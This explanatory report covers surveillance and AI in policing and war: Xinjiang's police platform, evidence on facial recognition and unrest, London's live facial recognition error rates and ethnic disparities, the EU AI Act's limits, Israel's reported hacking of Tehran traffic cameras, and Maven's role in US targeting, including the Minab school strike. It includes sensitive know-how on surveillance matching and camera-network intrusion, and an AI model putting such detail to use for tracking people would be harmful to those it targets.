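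China's general data protection law, the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect in November 2021 and applies to state bodies as well as companies. It allows cameras and facial recognition in public places only where public security requires them, and only with clear signs. However, public security is the purpose the Xinjiang police claim. State bodies don't need consent to process data for their legal duties, and they needn't tell people if doing so would impede those duties. If they break the law, the usual remedy is an order from a higher authority to correct the problem. The law can therefore restrain a shop that scans its customers' faces much better than the police, who also have wide powers to collect personal and biometric data under a separate counter-terrorism law.

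### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The Xinjiang documents show how a police platform selects people, but not whether such technology makes a government more secure. The best statistical evidence comes from elsewhere in China and is fairly old. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition bought by local governments between 2013 and 2019. It combined nearly three million procurement contracts with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

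When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, it typically bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition for its police in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer new officers, which is modest evidence that machines could reduce a ruler's need for human helpers.

It was harder to measure whether the purchases worked. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology seem to cause unrest. The economists therefore predicted unrest from the weather, since a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a city join protests that are breaking out across China. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already owned more AI.

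Favourable weather was associated with a smaller increase in unrest where police had more AI. With an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation of favourable weather was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller, though the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about a half. A larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

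Purchases of AI, unlike the weather, were not random, so police forces that bought a lot of it may also have changed their methods in ways the data do not capture. The study doesn't show whether police used the technology to arrest organisers or whether people stayed at home because they feared the cameras. Its main analysis covers only purchases by prefectures, so it provides little evidence about Xinjiang, where the regional government signed almost 40 per cent of the police AI contracts. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their result is still the strongest evidence that such systems help a government suppress protest, and the technology they studied predates modern language models.

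### Language models and new purchases

Officers in Xinjiang did not have time to investigate every alert seriously, which limited what the platform could do. A language model could do part of that work by reading a suspect's messages, comparing them with the file and drafting interrogation questions. It could also flag when an official gave the same excuse for fifty villagers in a row.

In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) make a similar argument about a law that took effect in mid-2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. They argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. Nobody has yet shown that the state enforces it this way, but the prediction is reasonable for censorship, because a language model can judge what a post means even if it contains no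 banned word.

Direct evidence of how Chinese security agencies use language models is still thin. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that had misused its Claude models from December 2025. Anthropic could detect the operation because it used Anthropic's service. A foreign company would have no record of a police force running an open Chinese model on its own computers, so such disclosures will reveal only part of what goes on. Hong Kong also announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain" in September 2026.

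*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes cameras shown at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026. Their manufacturers said they could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. A camera can estimate a pulse from small changes in skin colour, but a fast pulse doesn't reveal a motive. An officer who already suspects someone may still treat the reading as proof.

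Government purchases give a better idea of how far the technology has spread. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, found police buying AI-enabled biometric systems across Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, which C4ADS found by searching for terms common in the security system (Tatlow and Feng 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*). Such records are strong evidence of what the police wanted and paid for, but weaker evidence that the systems work together. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an earlier study of some 76,000 procurement notices from across China, judged coordination "partial at best". The Xinjiang app had the same weakness, since officers could use it to report that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which a platform with access to police data from the rest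 of China would already have shown.

The platform had begun to spread by 2020. CETC, the state-owned military contractor that built it, sold a similar system for about $43 million to Yinchuan, a city in a region with many Hui Muslims. In Xinjiang, officials had started to use the data for other purposes, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and selecting Uyghurs for transfer to factories in other parts of China.

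### Exports

Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by the country's facial recognition firms, and found that a firm became about three times as likely to start exporting after its first police contract from a place with recent unrest. Domestic repression seems to have helped these firms compete in foreign markets. The same database also includes sales by companies from other countries, such as a German company's security equipment for a bridge to Hong Kong and Israeli technology for Brazil's federal police.

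Franco (2026), in *Beijing's Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan*, makes the stronger claim that China is exporting a whole method of control. Cameras and software are easy to export, but a government that wanted to copy Xinjiang would also need a reliable identity register, hundreds of thousands of officials to visit homes and the willingness to build camps. Most buyers lack at least one of these. But some governments may only want to find a few hundred opponents, and even a partial system could help them do that.

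### Sanctions, export controls and import bans

In August 2018 the United States, citing national security, put CETC and the subsidiary that developed the app on an export control list, which restricts their access to American technology. In October 2019 it listed 28 more organisations over the repression in Xinjiang, including police bureaus in the region and Hikvision, a large camera maker that had won a contract to supply the IJOP. Thermo Fisher, an American company whose DNA sequencers the Xinjiang police had bought, responded to pressure in February 2019 by saying it would stop selling to them.

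These measures came too late to stop the system from being built, and they have not stopped Chinese police from buying more. CETC's contract in Yinchuan dates from 17 months after the company was listed. Kondi found that Hikvision and Uniview, another camera maker under US sanctions, remain major suppliers to the police in all four regions. China built its surveillance industry with Western technology and partnerships, but it can now make most of what its police need. The sanctions may still have raised costs or delayed some projects, but procurement records can't show this. Controls on advanced AI chips might affect large language models more than cameras.

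Since 2022 the US communications regulator has largely stopped approving new surveillance equipment from Hikvision and its rival Dahua. This deprives the companies of some revenue and protects Americans from cameras that a foreign state might exploit, but it does not directly help people in Xinjiang. A separate American law, also in force since 2022, bars goods from Xinjiang unless the importer proves they were made without forced labour. This law targets the abuse more directly, since officials used the IJOP to choose workers for coercive labour programmes. But factories can still sell to other countries, and it is hard to trace a Uyghur worker's contribution to a product made elsewhere in China.

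Kondi recommends sanctioning distributors and end users as well as manufacturers. That would close a gap, because police often buy through intermediaries that are not under sanctions. The most important intermediaries are China's three largest telecommunications companies. They also carry most of the country's ordinary calls and internet traffic, so sanctions severe enough to change their behaviour would affect far more people than just the police.

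## Live facial recognition in London and the European Union's ban

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses live facial recognition to compare the faces of people who walk past its cameras with a watchlist of people it is looking for. It deletes the image of anyone who doesn't match, so most passers-by leave no record. Checkpoints in Xinjiang also matched faces to a list, but they sent data to a platform that kept a file on everyone. The Met first tried the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The European Union has banned police in its member states from using the technology this way, except in a few kinds of serious case.

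### From a face to an alert

The software first finds each face in the video, then rotates and resizes it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Its developers have trained it on many photographs so that the lists are similar for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. Modern networks learn what to encode during training, and few of the numbers have a meaning anyone could name, although South West Londoner describes the method as measuring features such as the distance between the eyes and nose.

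To compare two faces, the software calculates how closely their lists of numbers agree. One common method multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. If each list had only two numbers, a passer-by might be (0.6, 0.8), and two people on the watchlist might be (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Comparing the passer-by with the first person gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a strong match. Comparing the passer-by with the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, no resemblance. Companies scale their scores differently, so scores from different products can't be compared directly.

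If the best score for a passer-by exceeds a threshold, the system sends an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Poor light or a hat can lower the score of a true match, and a strong resemblance can raise the score of a false one, so no threshold separates true matches from false ones perfectly. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more suspects.

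The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. If 100,000 people walk past and the list has 10,000 pictures, the software makes a billion comparisons. At the same threshold, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts.

### Why a small error rate can still produce many false alerts

Suppose 20 of those 100,000 passers-by are on the list, and the system recognises 90 per cent of them and gives one false alert for every 6,000 other people. It then gives 18 true alerts and about 17 false ones. Nearly half the alerts are wrong because people not on the list outnumber those on it by 5,000 to one. If only two of the passers-by were on the list, about nine alerts in ten would be wrong.

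These error rates are close to those that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, found for the Met's software, made by the Japanese company NEC. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) used video from five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. About 400 people recruited for the study mixed with the public and walked past the cameras roughly ten times each. The laboratory later replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, with and without the recruits' own pictures, so it knew which matches were right. It then scaled down the number of false alerts to estimate how many there would be with a list of 10,000, because the Met's lists had all been shorter than that.

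Applied to the same 100,000 passers-by, the laboratory's results show how much depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | True alerts (of 20) | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 19 | 65 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 18 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 17 | 14 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 16 | under 4 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 16 | under 4 |

Adjusting how the software detects faces raised recognition to 89 per cent at a match threshold of 0.60, with one false alert per 6,000 people. Lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.56 finds three more wanted people but flags at least 60 more innocent ones. The recognition rates are probably optimistic, because the recruits' watchlist pictures were taken on the same day as their walks, whereas a custody photograph can be years old.

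### What the Met's cameras found

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, South West Londoner reported. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year, none of which led to an arrest. That is about one false alert per 290,000 faces, compared with one in 6,000 in the example. If every arrest followed a correct alert, about 1 per cent of alerts were wrong.

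The difference is mainly due to the threshold. The Met says it never sets this below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, at which the laboratory recorded no false alerts. The laboratory test was too small to measure a rate much below one in 25,000, and street use suggests that the true rate is far lower. The Met also sends its cameras to places where it expects to find wanted people, but this matters less, since it made about 29 arrests per 100,000 faces, not far from the example's 18 true alerts.

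The way police count false alerts may also keep the reported number low. They count an alert as false only if someone discovers the mistake, and nobody can check if officers lose the person in the crowd. The figures also leave out people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. According to the laboratory's results, that could be one in five of those who pass at a threshold of 0.64.

Two recent trials show how much the results depend on the location and the watchlist. In Croydon, in south London, the Met mounted cameras in fixed positions instead of on vans. The cameras scanned 470,000 people and gave one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the trial led to 173 arrests. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the rail police spent £320,000 on a London trial that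 scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match, making it as accurate as Croydon's by the usual measure of false alerts per face, but led to no arrests directly from facial recognition.

The Met also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats the figure. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. The Met chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and unusually high rates often fall by themselves. The police had also used facial recognition there before the trial, so the figure doesn't compare a year with cameras to a year without them.

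Even when an alert is correct, police may stop someone who has done nothing wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were on the list because of their past convictions. Some people will think such checks worthwhile, but the false alert rate doesn't measure the burden they place on the people stopped.

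The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to police forces in England and Wales. The Met planned to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of news reports. In November, 100 Met officers were trying out handheld facial recognition, which Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, criticised for scanning people without their consent.

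An officer with a handheld device chooses whom to scan, as the deputy in Oklahoma chose which car to look up. When Mansfield tested this use, the software always put the right person first if that person was in the database. But it ran without a threshold and returned the six closest faces, so it would have returned six possible identities even for someone who wasn't in the database. A threshold of 0.66 would have removed these false candidates, except for a pair of identical twins, and missed only five correct matches.

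### Errors by ethnicity

At a threshold of 0.60, the Met's software recognised 91 per cent of Asian recruits, 89 per cent of white recruits and 86 per cent of black recruits when they were on the list. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, although the result for black women, 83 per cent, came very close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Crowding clearly reduced recognition, which fell from 91 to 85 per cent when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera.

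False alerts are the more serious problem because they can lead police to stop an innocent person. At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly flagged 22 black, eight Asian and three white recruits, though white recruits made 45 per cent of the walks and black recruits 29 per cent. At 0.60, it wrongly flagged seven people, none of them white. Mansfield judged this number too small to establish a difference and recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above.

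Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that at some settings the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which the police present as reassurance. Researchers at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the improvement in accuracy but said fairness and accountability still needed work. According to *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, the academic who led an earlier independent review argued that the test does not support claims of bias-free use.

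The academic has the better argument. Finding no significant difference among seven people does not show that there is none. If errors had occurred at random among the recruits, all seven would have come from ethnic minorities only about 1.5 per cent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the question was chosen after the result was known, but it is a good reason to look at what happens on the street.

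In London, eight of the Met's ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025 involved black people. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But a small sample can be informative when the imbalance is large. Even if 40 per cent of the people scanned had been black, about three times their share of London's population, the probability of eight or more out of ten occurring by chance would be only about 1 per cent.

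The software may not be the only cause. If a watchlist contains many black men, a black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it. The remedy depends on the cause, but the effect on the person police stop is the same. The absolute numbers are also tiny compared with the 962 arrests that resulted from the same deployments, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

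The National Physical Laboratory found the same pattern in a different product. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused the 2022 video and pictures. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, only three recruits set off false alerts. At 50, ten did, and the false alert rate for black women was about five times the average. With a list of 18,000, that would mean one false alert for every 375 black women who walked past. Police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000 in most situations, and the laboratory judged the system inequitable at a threshold of 50.

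The largest differences appeared in software that searches stored images. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the product then used by the Police National Database, which holds images from across the country. At a low threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The rate was 9.9 per cent for black women and 0.4 per cent for black men, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, and police forces can start using it in 2027.

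### The court case and the planned law

England and Wales have no statute specifically on facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, persuaded the Court of Appeal that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The force's rules had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras.

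Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the Met stopped after a false match in 2024, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a similar challenge to the Met's policy. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, also considered the police's use of the technology unlawful. In 2026 the High Court ruled for the Met. The Met said the court found that the policy complied with human rights law and contained clear, precise and effective safeguards.

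The judgment concerned whether one force's policy was lawful, and Parliament can still decide that police should use the cameras less. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, went further than the judgment when he said afterwards that the question was no longer whether to use the technology but why the police would choose not to. Other forces may have weaker policies. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, has observed differences in practice between forces.

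The government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) sets out plans for specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and a single independent regulator. In extreme cases, the regulator could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police would have to use independently tested systems and follow a statutory code, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect the police to use facial recognition to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

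The proposed limit on where police can put the cameras looks weak. Officers would have to believe that wanted people could be in the area. On the days of the laboratory's test, an estimated 24,000 to 38,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street. At the Met's 2025 arrest rate, police would arrest about 7 to 11 people in a crowd of that size. Officers could therefore meet the condition there on any day of the year. A limit on the kinds of offence that justify a search would restrict them much more.

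In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new regulator would have enough money and expertise. As of mid-November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the rules.

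### What the EU forbids

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. A longer list covers high-risk uses, including hiring, much police work and safety components in infrastructure, which remain legal if makers and users meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to disclosure rules, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act does not regulate most other software.

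The bans have applied since February 2025. One of them forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which covers London's camera vans almost exactly. The Act allows three exceptions, each only when strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
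- to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, police can use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and must limit the time, the area and the people covered. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and obtain approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use.

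The Met could meet some of these conditions when it looks for a rape suspect. But its deployments search for many people at once, for many reasons, and senior officers approve them without going to a judge. The EU's ban would prohibit the checks on registered sex offenders at the carnival, because a past conviction is not one of the exceptions.

Article 5 also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or camera footage. It forbids using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation, with some allowance for police work. Its ban on using AI to read emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, so European police could still buy cameras like those at the Beijing equipment fair, which supposedly detect a suspect's state of mind. The law would class such cameras as high-risk.

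### How member states have used the exceptions

The exceptions apply only if a member state adopts them in its own law, and it can adopt fewer than the Act allows. The German state of Hesse passed such a law, and in July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live facial recognition near the main station. With a judge's order, they can look for missing people, victims of trafficking and people who pose a terrorist threat. This is close to what the Act's drafters intended. However, the limits only restrict whom the police can put on the list of people they are looking for, and the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past. A later government can widen the list without buying new equipment.

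Hungary tested the limits of the ban in March 2025, when its parliament allowed Pride marches to be prohibited and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a march is far less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows real-time facial recognition. But Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute for matching, so the government can argue that the search isn't "real-time". The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other groups replied that the institute could return results quickly enough to count as real-time, since the Act includes short delays to prevent evasion. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest that June.

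The Act gives outsiders limited means to punish a police force that breaks its rules. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advised Britain against copying the Act, calling its safeguards vague at best and easy to get round at worst. This criticism is too harsh for the rule on live cameras, which requires outside approval that London's police do not need, but fairer for the rules on recorded footage.

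### Recorded footage and other gaps

Police can run the same matching software on recorded video. In London, the images usually come from security cameras, mobile phones or members of the public, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, and an officer reviews any match. In October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, Crow's Nest reported.

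The AI Act allows police to run facial recognition searches on recorded footage but classes them as high-risk. To search for a particular suspect, police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval for the first identification of a suspect from evidence linked to the crime, such as a face on a shop's camera. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

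There is a good reason to treat recordings differently from live scanning. Detectives who compare one face from a robbery with their custody photographs do not need to scan a whole crowd, and they have time to check the result. But searching a month of footage from a city's cameras for one face can reveal a person's routine, much as a month of licence plate records can, and this intrudes far more than scanning that person once as they walk past a police van in Croydon.

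The ban also covers only police use of live identification. It doesn't apply to national security agencies, and a shop that scans its customers falls mainly under data protection law. Companies can still make and sell the systems, so a European firm can export one to a government with fewer restrictions.

As with licence plate records, much depends on how long the camera's owner keeps the footage. EU data protection law requires owners to delete personal data they no longer need, but sets no fixed limit on how many days they may keep video.

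## Iran in 2026: hacked traffic cameras and AI-assisted targeting

Laws that restrict how police forces and companies run surveillance cameras do not stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking the cameras. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Israel had been watching the area through Iran's traffic cameras.

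### What the cameras showed

According to the newspaper's account, reprinted in The News International as *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and sent the images to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials liked to park their own cars. Software added such details to files that listed the guards' addresses, working hours, routes to work and the officials they usually protected.

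These files were patterns of life for the guards, but Israel wanted them mainly for what they revealed about the officials the guards protected. Even when a leader stays out of sight, his drivers still have to travel to work. Once an analyst knows which guards accompany which official, their parked cars can suggest whether he is in the building.

Khamenei did not live in hiding, so Israel mainly needed to know when he would be in his office and who would be with him. The cameras were one of hundreds of sources and probably not the decisive one. Together with hacked mobile phone networks, they indicated that a meeting of senior officials was going ahead that morning, but the CIA also had a human source, which the Financial Times called "even more concrete". *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the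 United States and Israel had intended to start the war on Friday night but waited until Saturday because the CIA had learned of the meeting. Israel also disrupted about a dozen phone masts nearby, so that anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy signal.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed Financial Times sources. Two of them described the access to the cameras and mentioned the human source, and one of the two also described the view of the parked cars. The CIA declined to comment on the human source. The two Israeli intelligence veterans who spoke under their own names discussed their services' culture and history, not the cameras. Articles by Lawfare and CTech rely on the same report, so they don't confirm it independently. Israeli officials may also have wanted Iran to distrust its own equipment. Still, the account is plausible. Iran had done something similar on a smaller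 scale during the 2025 war, when it hacked cameras in Jerusalem to see missile damage that Israeli censors had kept off the air.

### A surveillance network turned on its owner

Berman writes that the Iranian state appears to use its cameras to identify and pursue protesters and other opponents. At the United Nations' *HRC Press Conference* (2025), UN investigators condemned Iran's wider use of surveillance to crush dissent. The camera network was useful to Israel for the same reasons it is useful to the Iranian state. The cameras cover the whole city, so a viewer can follow someone from home to work, and they are connected, so neither the police nor an intruder has to visit each one. A rule against officers looking up a minister's car would not stop an intruder from doing so.

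Democracies that build such networks run the same risk. A foreign service with access to America's licence plate databases could find out where an intelligence officer's car is parked overnight.

Deleting footage quickly would limit what police can learn from old records, but it does little to stop an intruder who copies the live images and keeps a separate archive. Collecting less data works better. If a city only wants to time its traffic lights, its cameras could count passing cars and send just the number, so an intruder would learn only how busy the road was. This is the only one of the remedies that still protects people after a break-in, but police could no longer use the cameras to find protesters, so a government like Iran's is unlikely to choose it. It might instead remove the cameras around its leaders' offices. That would protect only the leaders, and only a little, because their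 guards would still drive past cameras in the rest of the city.

If each district had its own camera system, with no connection to the others or to the internet, a break-in would expose only that district. However, the police could no longer search the whole city from one screen, and a bribed technician could still let an outsider in.

Owners can also secure the cameras themselves by updating their software, replacing default passwords and monitoring what data leaves the network. A thousand cameras that each send one megabit per second produce about 11 terabytes a day, so a second copy going abroad should be easy to notice. An intruder who copies video from only a few cameras at a time would be much harder to detect. These precautions would probably stop most criminals, such as those who hacked home cameras in South Korea, but are less likely to stop an intelligence service that can keep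 trying for years. Even perfectly secure cameras might not have saved Khamenei, since the phone networks and the CIA's source would still have provided intelligence.

### How Maven helps choose targets

The operation against Khamenei took years of intelligence work on a small group of people. In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces also hit more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines data from sources such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. AI does the first analysis, such as counting the vehicles in an image, and human analysts check the results.

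For the Iran campaign, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The American version of Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

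Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 targets within a month. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

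### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead.

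The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that by 2017 at the latest it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that Central Command officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

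Later reports help explain why nobody corrected the record. According to Torpey, one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. CNN reported that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. These warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).

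In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. According to Torpey's summary of that investigation, staff expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. They entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day.

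Albergotti's sources blame people instead. They say analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information that AI could have found, since even a simple internet search turned up the school. A former defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list before anyone used Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites an American strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021.

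These explanations are compatible. The old record put the school on the list, and the warnings gave commanders a reason to check it. Staff who believed the software had already checked the target would have been less likely to check it themselves. The Afghan strikes show that armies can make such mistakes without Maven, but a faster process causes more deaths at the same error rate. If one record in 1,000 describes a building that has since become a school or a clinic, a force that strikes 50 targets will probably hit no such buildings, while one that strikes 13,000 will hit about 13.

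Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. According to two people who know the company's contracts, the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Palantir may be right that Maven was not meant to do this in February, but the company added the features quickly, which suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for such a check before the war.

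Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported, although officials had told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

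Until the report appears, the claim that staff trusted Maven too much depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may have colleagues to protect. UN investigators reported in September that they had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

### How much time was there to check?

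A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That is all the time a single reviewer working without a break would have had for each, but 100 reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have had almost two and a half hours per target. So the pace alone doesn't show that the checks were careless.

Most of the checking should also have taken place before the war. A person briefed on the operation told the Financial Times that the United States and Israel had planned the attack for months. If an analyst needs two hours to compare new and old satellite images of a site and search public maps, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. Planners added hundreds of targets in the final weeks, according to the Washington Post, but there would still have been time to check them this way.

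The shortage was therefore mainly a matter of staffing and priorities. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. At two hours per site, ten people could check 1,000 sites in five weeks, while one person would need almost a year. No one on these teams looked at the Minab site before the strike.

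Final approval is harder to divide among many people. According to the Washington Post, a three-star commander usually gives it after legal advisers have reviewed the target. A commander who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need 83 hours, so in practice he has to trust his staff's work. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, and Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions. A human may well have made the final decision on Minab, but that decision depended on the accuracy of the file the commander received.

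Israel had a stricter rule for striking a target as important as Khamenei. Two senior officers, working independently, had to confirm with high certainty that he was there and who was with him. An army could not do this for 13,000 targets at the same speed, but it could require a second person to check any building whose record is several years old.

### Minimum standards for review

The most useful rule at Minab would have been a limit on how old the evidence could be. The targeting software could block a strike on a fixed site until someone had compared the record with a recent image. A warning would be weaker, because a commander in a hurry could dismiss it. Moving targets would need an exception, because a missile launcher may drive away within minutes. Cooper argues that AI helps American forces decide faster than the enemy can react. That speed matters much less when the target is a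 building that has stood in the same place for years.

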